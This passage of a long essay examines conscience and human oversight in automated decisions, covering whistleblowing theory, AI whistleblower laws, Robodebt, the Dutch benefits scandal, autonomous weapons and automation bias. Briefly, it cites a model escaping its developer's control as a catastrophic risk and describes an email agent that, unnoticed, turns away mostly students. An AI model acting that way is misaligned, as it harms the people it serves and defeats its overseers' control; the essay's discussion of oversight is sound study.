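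The agreement is weak in software. Neither the ACM nor the IEEE can do much more than expel a member, and people can write software for a living without joining either. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the ACM code on 63 students and 105 professional developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). Telling participants to consider the code had no observed effect on their answers to 11 ethical scenarios. This is a poor test of Davis's idea, though, because in the study nobody was pressing participants to do wrong and they had no colleagues to rely on.

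### When an engineer has a duty to go public

Richard De George, a philosopher of business, set out an influential account of whistleblowing in the early 1980s. He thought an employee may go public if:

1. the company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public;
2. she has told her immediate superior about it;
3. she has then tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

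She has a duty to go public only if she also has:

4. documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial person;
5. good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change.

De George wanted to avoid demanding heroism. But Boisjoly could not have met the fourth condition, which requires convincing evidence, because on the night of the teleconference he had no figures that would persuade a sceptic. The fifth condition, which requires good reason to believe that speaking out will bring change, also has an odd result, since the better a company is at discrediting its critics, the less duty those critics have to speak.

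Davis's *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) instead bases the duty to speak out on complicity, meaning responsibility for other people's wrongdoing that comes from contributing to it. In Davis's view, an employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she justifiably and correctly believes that her organisation is doing a serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. She need not show that speaking out will prevent any harm.

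Davis tested both accounts on the case of Boisjoly, who spoke publicly only when he testified to the Commission. By then nothing he revealed could save the crew, so De George's account does not easily explain why he had a duty to speak. On Davis's account, he had that duty because he believed Thiokol was misleading investigators, and his silence would have helped it do so. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald had already told the Commission that the teleconference had taken place.

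The complicity account also works better for Volkswagen. The harm from extra nitrogen oxides is spread thinly over millions of people, so an engineer in 2006 might honestly have doubted that it was serious enough to meet De George's standard, but she must have known that her code existed to deceive regulators. However, bystanders have fewer duties under Davis's account. A Volkswagen accountant whose work had nothing to do with the engine, and who found the documents by chance, might have had no duty to speak under it, although she could have ended the fraud. It seems better to treat the two accounts as separate reasons for speaking than to choose between them. De George's reason applies to anyone who can prevent a serious harm, and Davis's to those whose own work is part of the wrong.

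### Legal protection for AI developers' employees

A California law, SB 53, has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, a company that develops the most powerful AI models may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. They may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter.

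The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that it is unclear how many people this includes. It excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for danger. A catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. An engineer can rarely calculate in advance whether a risk meets this definition. However, any employee can report a suspected breach of the law, including a company's false statements about such risks.

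In the European Union, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. In a guide written before that date, Koivula and Koch explain that the directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Whistleblowers can report to a public authority without first telling the company. They can go to the press if nobody acts properly on their report, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. The employer has to show that any punishment was unrelated to the report. But Koivula and Koch warn that some member states had put the directive into national law badly, and that it may not cover risks from models that a company uses only internally.

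The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but that it was still pending in early November. It would cover contractors and former employees, and let them report a company's failure to respond to a danger even if the company had broken no law. According to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley wants the law partly because AI companies have allegedly used severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage people from going to the government. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell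 & Moring expects divided government to make the timing of any AI law uncertain.

SB 53 would give an engineer at the benefits office little protection, because the office's fraud model is far too small for the law to cover. She could rely on California's older whistleblower law if she reasonably believed the office was acting illegally. In Europe, she could rely on the EU whistleblower directive if she suspected a breach of the AI Act or data protection law. If she thought the model was lawful and accurate but cruel, these laws would not protect her for saying so in public.

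## Caseworkers' discretion and its transfer to software

An engineer who thinks a lawful fraud model is cruel can only argue with the people who own it, but a caseworker may be able to decide a case differently. Discretion is the freedom a rule or system leaves an official in deciding a particular case. If a rule stops a month's benefit for anyone who misses an appointment "without good reason", the caseworker decides whether a sick child or a late bus counts, and how much proof to ask for.

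In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that officials who deal with the public make policy by deciding cases. Police officers, teachers and caseworkers have vague or conflicting instructions and too little time for everyone, so they develop routines. If most caseworkers in a city accept a late bus as a good reason for missing an appointment, that city has a lenient policy, whatever the minister intended. Lipsky did not think this discretion always helped claimants, because officials also ration their help by making people wait or by spending their time on the clients who seem most likely to succeed.

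Discretion lets an official act on her own judgement without disobeying anyone. A caseworker who accepts a late bus as an excuse is doing her job. If the rule listed the permitted excuses and left out late buses, she would have to choose between breaking the rule and doing what she thinks is wrong.

### How the power to decide moves

Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that computers were moving discretion away from caseworkers. They drew on Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines, and described three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official reads the file, perhaps meets the claimant, and decides. In a screen-level bureaucracy, she types the facts into fixed fields and the software works out the result, although she can still choose how to describe an awkward case. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software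 takes its data from other databases and issues most decisions without her. The remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

When software decides cases, system analysts and software designers are the key actors. A designer who chooses whether to count income by the year or by the fortnight may affect more people than a caseworker does in a career. Bovens and Zouridis thought that agencies automated in this way applied the law almost perfectly, but they asked who would control the designers' discretion and how difficult cases would get fair treatment.

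When power moves from caseworkers to software designers, only part of the role of conscience can move with it. A designer can judge whether a rule is fair, but Aquinas described conscience as applying what one knows to an individual case, and she has no individual cases in front of her. She can't notice, for example, that one claimant lost his job in December. Nobody can make that judgement unless someone can look at his file and change the result. A designer can leave a way for odd cases to reach a person, and if she leaves none, she should be able to say why.

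### How Robodebt created false debts

Under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits between 2015 and 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview of how the scheme worked.

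Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. Robodebt's software divided the total evenly among the fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rates were more complicated.) Mia works for half the year, earns $1,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Then she loses her job, truthfully reports that she is earning nothing, and receives $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. She owes nothing, but the software reaches a different answer:

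1. Mia's employer reported that she earned $13,000 during the year.
2. Divided by 26, that makes $500 a fortnight.
3. With earnings of $500, her benefit should have been $300, because she loses half of the $400 above the limit.
4. She received $500, so the government overpaid her by $200 in each of 13 fortnights, or $2,600.
5. A penalty of 10 per cent brings her debt to $2,860.

The calculation would have been right if Mia had earned the same amount every fortnight. But many people on benefits move in and out of casual work, and the law counted actual fortnightly income so that they would get help when they earned little or nothing.

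The department first wrote to people, asking them to go online and explain the difference between their own figures and the employer's. The software averaged Mia's income if she had moved house and never saw the letter. It could also do so if she logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned $13,000 that year.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give details. From September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 notices a week, and people had to disprove the debts themselves. Some of the debts went back five years or more, although the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people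 respond online. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

### The staff who objected

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, recognised the problem before the scheme began. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, collects the warnings. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director, wrote that the proposal was "flawed" because averaging was inconsistent with the law. The department's lawyers gave similar advice. In January 2015 two more managers objected, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, emailed her concerns.

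In February, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for the Cabinet said the plan needed none. The proposal did not mention averaging, and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Cabinet approved it that month. So some people at the design stage made the right judgement in time, but they did not have the power to stop the scheme.

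Compliance officers raised the alarm again once they saw the cases. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff had to ignore evidence and "'collude' in raising a debt where none should exist". A year later she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, because she feared Campbell's staff were misleading Campbell. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor retired in mid-2017 after no one acted on her warnings.

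Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, is suing the government over how it treated her after she objected. *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment* (Neilson, 2026) reports her claim that a team leader told her in 2016 that she could carry on with the work, ask for a transfer, or find a job outside the public service. The government denies that it received her concerns about lawfulness. Another officer told the Royal Commission that managers had said it was not their staff's role to question policy.

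That answer resembles Weber's account of official duty, but Weber's official could obey because a superior had heard the objection and would take responsibility for the order. Here, officials had briefed the Cabinet without mentioning the disputed method. Taylor also wanted the department to follow the law, rather than to put her own values above it.

Her first complaint came months before the online system opened, when staff still raised the averaged debts by hand. Their involvement did not protect people like Mia, because the department had told them to disregard what they could see in the file. Automation then removed most of the staff who might have noticed the mistake, and let the department repeat it far more often.

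### How long the scheme lasted, and what happened to officials

By January 2017 the press was running many stories about false debts and about families who had received demands at Christmas. One was about a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services sent him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion and untruthfully claimed that the scheme had changed since. In April he reported that the software's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report for the next two years.

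When tribunals set aside some of the debts, the department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging other people's income. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General advised that averages could not prove a debt. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

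Consequences for officials came slowly. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) found that 12 current and former public servants had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Of these breaches, 42 were failures of care and diligence and 10 were failures of honesty or integrity. No sanction went further than demotion, and people who had already left could not be sanctioned. The broadcaster SBS reports that Campbell accounted for 12 of the breaches and Renée Leon, her successor, for 13. According to the news agency AAP, Campbell had failed to seek legal advice and had let averaging resume when she should have known the debts could be wrong.

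Many of the officials defended themselves by saying they had never broken a rule in their careers. Their purchases had passed audits and their security clearances were in order. They seem to have judged their work by whether they had followed procedure, which gave them no reason to ask how the letters affected the people who received them. Several of the most senior officials blamed their junior staff or said they had been too busy.

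The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people and cleared four of them, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. Morrison was the minister who had taken the plan to Cabinet, and he later became prime minister. The report found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, in part by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first reply to him. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use their key admissions.

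Wilson's case is the most troubling for anyone who hopes that conscience will protect an organisation, because someone who objects once, is overruled and stays may later have a reason to want the objection forgotten. She saw the problem in January 2015 and said so. Two years later she helped to hide it, when admitting it would have meant explaining why the scheme had gone ahead anyway.

### A legal memo in the Netherlands

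The Dutch tax office wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2006 it routinely stopped payments on suspicion and asked parents for information afterwards, according to *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), a report to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Software helped choose which claims to check, but officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency.

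In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, reviewed one such group of about 300 families. She wrote in a memo that stopping their benefits had been illegal and that the office should compensate them. Managers discussed the memo and did nothing, as Dutch News' *Senior civil servants did see ‘explosive’ benefit scandal memo* (2021) reports. The memo resurfaced in 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Palmen later became the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents, according to Dutch News' *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024).

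Palmen, much like Mason in Australia, had the right expertise and wrote to the right people. Neither had the authority to stop a payment system, and the people who did could disregard a memo without giving a reason.

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were freer to act on their doubts. Screeners there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The software estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of another call, or to be taken from home, and shows the screener the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for removal from home is 18 or more, a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate.

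Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had been calculating certain scores from incorrect data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the mistake as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score on the screen and the screener's decision.

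The screeners' decisions changed markedly after the tool's introduction, which shows that they used it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it, so automation bias evidently did not dominate their decisions.

This result is limited because most of the displayed scores were the same as the correct ones or very close, so large errors were uncommon. Also, a "wrong" score was one that differed from what the model would have produced with the right data, so catching such an error does not show that the judgement about the child was right.

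Allegheny's screeners had more room to use their judgement than Robodebt's compliance officers did. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so if the score suggested low risk but the records showed several earlier investigations, they had grounds to question it. The county told them that the score was one consideration among several and did not expect them to follow it every time. They also decided before anything happened to the family, whereas Robodebt's compliance officers, if they saw the case at all, often saw it after the debt had gone out. Taylor could see that a debt was false as clearly as any screener could see that a score was odd, but she had no supervisor who could authorise her to act on it.

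### The case against discretion

Discretion also allows prejudice and favouritism. In 1960 Louisiana denied benefits to mothers whose homes officials judged not "suitable", for instance because a child had been born outside marriage. More than 20,000 children lost their support, and the great majority were Black. Claimants in that position had good reason to want a fixed rule. They could read it, show that they met it and appeal if it was ignored, but they could do much less about an official's opinion of their homes.

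People can be just as biased when they overrule software. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of American judges who received risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. The gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants grew after the scores were introduced, partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. In Allegheny County, human decisions may have had the opposite effect. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that screeners' decisions reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children to 9 per cent, from the 20 per cent that the software alone would have produced. Whether the human step makes a system more or less fair therefore has to be measured.

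A conscientious caseworker may prefer a rule to her own judgement because she knows that she warms to claimants who remind her of her family and is harsher late in the afternoon. Following the rule can then be her own moral decision, made for the sake of the people she would otherwise treat worse. This differs from following the rule to avoid thinking about them.

This is a good argument for rules, but it does not show that she should defer to software. In Australia the rule was to count what people earned each fortnight, and the software did not do this. Taylor would have followed the rule if her managers had let her. A rule also does not become fair because everyone applies it strictly. For years, Dutch officials and courts held that parents who could not prove they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative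 court abandoned that reading only in 2019.

An office can reduce the danger of partiality by recording every override with its reasons and checking who benefits. It could also let caseworkers cancel a debt the software proposes but not create one without evidence. A caseworker might still cancel debts mostly for people she likes. But a wrongly cancelled debt loses the public some money, while a false debt can take money a family needs for rent, and the family is much less likely than the office to have a lawyer.

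## The argument that a human decision-maker preserves moral agency

If software may propose a debt but only a caseworker may confirm it, there still seems to be a conscience in the system. Armies, banks and governments often promise something similar when people worry about decisions by machine: a human will have the final say. The argument behind the promise runs like this:

1. Some decisions that harm people ought to rest on moral reasons, and someone ought to answer for them.
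2. Only human beings can act on moral reasons and answer for what they do.
3. A person who approves each act that software proposes is acting on such reasons and can answer for it.
4. So human approval preserves moral agency in the system.

Few people would deny that stopping a poor family's income calls for moral reasons. But the claim that only human beings can be moral agents is a little too narrow. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that present machines are not moral agents, but that states and other formal organisations can be. A benefits agency might therefore be morally responsible for a decision that nobody in it made personally. Still, the agency will only notice the letter in a claimant's file if somebody reads it or a procedure detects it.

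### The power not to fire

While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had an enemy soldier in his sights. The man was half dressed and holding up his trousers as he ran. Orwell was entitled to shoot him but didn't want to, because the man looked too much like a fellow human being.

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus bases an argument on a soldier's ability to refrain from killing. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he points out that soldiers have often not fired on the enemy even under orders. An autonomous weapon carries out its programming once it has picked a target, so nobody can revise the decision to kill. Leveringhaus thinks that mercy can be better than killing even when killing is permissible. He does not claim that the enemy soldier has a right to be spared, and his argument does not depend on human dignity. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, does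 link the two ideas, treating agency as a component of dignity.

One difficulty is that modern war had already made mercy rare. NATO's pilots over Kosovo dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on coordinates they were given, and never saw the people below. Leveringhaus answers that a pilot still has to decide whether to press the button, and accepts that his argument implies many existing weapons are worse than people assume. He also concedes that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced casualties, this could outweigh the loss of human agency, so his argument only raises the standard that such weapons have to meet.

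### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, summarises their view that deploying an autonomous weapon would be wrong even if it made moral decisions as well as a human, because it can't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule of war but has no sense of why killing matters. Most people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers, however good its record. Purves and his colleagues do allow that a much better record could outweigh this objection.

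Real soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred or because they enjoy it. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a machine that can't act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On that view, human soldiers' reasons make them preferable to machines only if we imagine ideal soldiers, who always act for the right reasons.

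Another objection is that when an officer launches a cruise missile, we ask about her reasons, not the missile's. If an autonomous weapon is more like a missile than a soldier, the officer who launches it could have the right reasons, and it would matter less that the weapon has none. This is harder to argue the more decisions are left to the weapon after launch.

### What Petrov saw and what he inferred

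Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of one American missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov had a few minutes to report to his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as the flames of missiles.

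In later interviews, Petrov said he would have expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. No other source had confirmed its report, although ground radar could not have detected a missile so soon. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he'd had "a funny feeling in my gut", and he later said his confidence had been no better than 50-50.

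These reasons are technical, and any good analyst might have thought of them. But if the chances were about even, the evidence could not settle which report Petrov should make. If he called a real attack a false alarm, his leaders would lose time to retaliate, but the missiles would land either way. If he called a false alarm real, he might help to start a nuclear war. Deciding by comparing those two mistakes is a moral judgement. We can't know whether Petrov did so consciously, but in effect he wanted proof of an attack before reporting one. The managers at Morton Thiokol put the burden of proof the other way round when they asked their engineers to prove that Challenger would fail.

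Petrov's case is good evidence that a person can contribute something a program's designers left out. It is weaker evidence that a human is necessary, since the designers could have written a rule to treat a warning of only five missiles with suspicion. Petrov also wasn't deciding whether to fire, because any order to retaliate would have come from people well above him.

His circumstances were unusually favourable too. He had one alarm to judge, understood the system's faults, and could report his own conclusion. He had trained as an engineer, and he later said that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, might have passed the warning on. If he was right, having a human in the bunker did not by itself ensure that anyone would question the warning.

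### Six hundred recommendations in a day

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a person who approves an act has made a moral judgement about it. Suppose that in a ten-hour shift, one reviewer at a benefits office receives 600 recommendations to stop a payment. Ten per cent are wrong, and she cannot tell which without checking. Reading the file and telephoning the family takes 15 minutes per case.

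- She has 600 minutes, so she can check 40 cases.
- If she picks them at random, she can expect 4 of the 40 to be wrong, and we can assume she catches all of them.
- The 600 recommendations include 60 wrong ones, so 56 get past her.
- She approves the other 560 recommendations without judging them.

Even this is generous, because the 40 checks take up her whole shift and leave no time to press the button for the rest. If she divides her time equally instead, she has one minute for each family, in which she might spot a misspelt name but not a violent partner.

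Even if better software pointed the reviewer to the most doubtful cases, and all 40 she checked were wrong, 20 wrong recommendations would still get through. The office would need 15 reviewers to check everything.

Experiments have measured how real reviewers behave, but the arithmetic would hold even for a perfect reviewer. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give further reasons why a person in the loop may not be in control. She may not understand the system or may be unable to follow all of its steps. They also describe judgement as a resource that runs out with fatigue and stress, so her checks are likely to get worse as she does more of them.

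Leveringhaus wants someone to have the power to refuse, and the reviewer technically has it in all 600 cases. Purves and his colleagues want the act to be done for the right reasons, but for 560 families her only reason is that the software recommended it. Her power to refuse also gives Leveringhaus's defence little support in those 560 cases, because Orwell held back in response to what he saw and she hasn't looked at them.

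A defender could fairly reply that the office should hire the other 14 reviewers, but that makes the argument conditional. Human approval preserves moral agency only over the decisions that somebody had the time, knowledge and authority to judge. In this office, that is 40 decisions a day.

The reviewer can still help the other 560. Her 40 checks are a random sample, and 4 errors in 40 suggest a true error rate between 3 and 24 per cent. After five such days, with about 20 errors in 200 checks, she could narrow this to between 6 and 15 per cent. She could then tell the director that at least one family in twenty is losing its money by mistake, which may do more good than any single refusal.

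### Tracking and tracing

In 2013 Richard Moyes, of the British campaign group Article 36, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, partly because he thought pressing a button was not enough. He gave little detail about what would be enough. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in 2018.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The benefits office could test this by adding a letter from a women's refuge to a file. If the file is among the 40 that the reviewer checks, she keeps the payment going, but if it is among the other 560, the payment stops as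 it would have without the letter. So the office fails the tracking condition for most families, even though a human approves every decision.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or runs the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. The reviewer probably doesn't qualify, but the director might. An office can therefore meet one condition without meeting the other.

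It also matters which reasons a system tracks. Baum and colleagues borrow the example of a self-driving car that brakes and gives way perfectly but ignores its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a reviewer whose manager counts closed files could complete every form correctly while the office drives families into debt.

Wood (2026), writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, thinks the tracking condition is too strict. He imagines setting his office thermostat and forgetting that he is expecting a colleague with a medical condition who could fall ill in a cold room. The thermostat can't respond to that reason for keeping the room warm, but Wood says he still controls it and is at fault. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air also controls the gun, and uses that control criminally.

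Wood is right that a person can be to blame for what a machine does even when the machine tracks no moral reasons, so tracking is a poor test of whether anyone is responsible. It is still a good test of whether a family's circumstances can affect what happens to them, as most people hope when they ask for a human decision.

### Exercising judgement beforehand

Wood also argues that a person can exercise meaningful control before a weapon is released and does not need to watch it afterwards. He calls the demand for human control over each attack a ban in disguise, because it would rule out defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles too quickly for anyone to approve each shot.

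Wood's main example is a weapon that detects and attacks tanks using radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or release it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in their fields, and set it to switch off after an hour. Wood argues that control depends on who sets the rules the weapon follows, which he calls the policy loop, not on who is present when it fires. *Meaningful human command* (2023) similarly proposes "advance control directives" that people draw up before deployment.

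Wood accepts that this works only if the commander acts in good faith and the weapon does not keep learning in the field. Leveringhaus is more doubtful that people can predict what such weapons will do. He asks what would stop an autonomous submarine from mistaking a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel, and how anyone would regain control of it once it was at sea. With the anti-tank weapon, one risk is that a farmer goes out at night because rain is coming. The commander would be answerable for taking that risk, but nobody would be there to see the farmer and hold fire.

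People who set limits in advance can remain answerable and still exercise a good deal of judgement, but they give up the power to spare a particular person.

Wood and Rebera argue that good judgement can't be fully written down as rules, because if it could, engineers would probably have coded it already. They think people should use their judgement to decide when to rely on software they don't fully understand. They describe a commander whose adversary is mobilising but has not yet attacked. She can cope with the current threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She might then let software launch interceptors at incoming missiles so that she can think properly about everything else. If she isn't at risk of running out of judgement, she should normally avoid such software. Exhausted people are often bad at noticing that they are exhausted, so Wood and Rebera would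 have superiors withhold these systems from anyone who can't assess her own limits.

The argument for automating urgent decisions gives a benefits office little reason to let software stop payments on its own. A commander under missile attack can't wait, but a benefits office can keep paying until somebody has read the file.

Baum and colleagues deal with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many small steps. They imagine a professor whose agent answers her email and declines meetings. Each refusal is sensible by itself, but over a week the agent turns away mostly students, because students tend to write at short notice. If she approved every message she would save no time, and no single message would reveal the pattern anyway. They recommend that she tell the agent in advance:

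- what it is for;
- what it may and may not do;
- which values and commitments it should weigh;
- when it must hand a matter back to her.

She then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight, and intend it to work alongside intervention in particular cases. They also hold that she must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

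In the benefits office, the director could forbid the software to stop any payment by itself and limit it to 40 recommendations a day. He could also require it to pass on every file that mentions a refuge, and he could read a sample of the cases it ignored. The reviewer would then have time to judge every recommendation she approved. Some fraud would continue for longer, and the director would have to defend that. Baum and colleagues discuss the danger of an illusion of control. A director who has written careful instructions may stop checking whether the software follows them.

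### How the law words the requirement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having somebody click "approve", so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

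In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made the rules on automated decisions harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. A benefits office that approved 560 recommendations unread would struggle to argue that it had not drawn strongly on them.

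Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the Act sets no minimum time for a check, and a person who is able to reverse an output may never do so. For a few uses of biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

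These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as deciding on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act does not cover military systems.

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. Trained operators must be able to readily understand the weapon and switch its functions on and off, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. This is close to Wood's view that people can exercise judgement by setting limits beforehand. Recent United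 Nations talks on autonomous weapons have used a similarly flexible phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

The reviewer with 600 recommendations would therefore be judged differently under different rules. A court applying Article 22 could ask what she did in a particular family's case, and usually she would have done nothing. A regulator applying Article 14 would first check whether she had the means to intervene, and the office could point to her training and her "reject" button. An officer working under the Pentagon's directive might not have to approve individual targets if others had already judged the weapon and its limits acceptable.

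## What experiments and field studies show about human reviewers

In the example of 600 recommendations a day, the reviewer caught every mistake in the files she had time to check. Real reviewers sometimes approve a mistake that is in plain view because a machine recommended it.

### Why people accept wrong recommendations

This habit, automation bias, can lead to two kinds of error. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she follows the software's recommendation to stop a payment even though the file shows the family is entitled to it. She makes an error of omission if she misses a problem because the software gave no warning. Complacency is the related habit of checking a system less and less because it has worked so far.

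Psychologists measured these errors in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999, students watched a set of gauges, and some students also had a computer that was supposed to announce every important event. Those with the computer missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed about 3 per cent. The students with the computer also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always right.

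Part of the explanation is that once software is checking for fraud, a busy caseworker turns her attention to something else. People also trust a system more when it has a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. So when an office improves its software, reviewers may find the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

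Disagreeing is also harder and riskier than agreeing. The caseworker can approve a recommendation with one click, but if she rejects it she has to give reasons, falls behind, and may get the blame if the family turns out to be cheating. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) describes a simulation with a similar trade-off. Participants imagined leaving their cat with a feeding robot while they went on holiday, and had to give up a jungle trip to phone and check on it. The robot worked several times and then failed. Taking the trip is understandable, since every earlier call would have found that the cat had been fed.

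An inattentive or trusting caseworker believes that the recommendation is right, but one who doubts it and approves it anyway because her manager counts rejections is acting against her own judgement. Training her to notice the software's mistakes won't help, because she wasn't misled.

People can also reject a machine's output when it is correct, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, judged that it was not.

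### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

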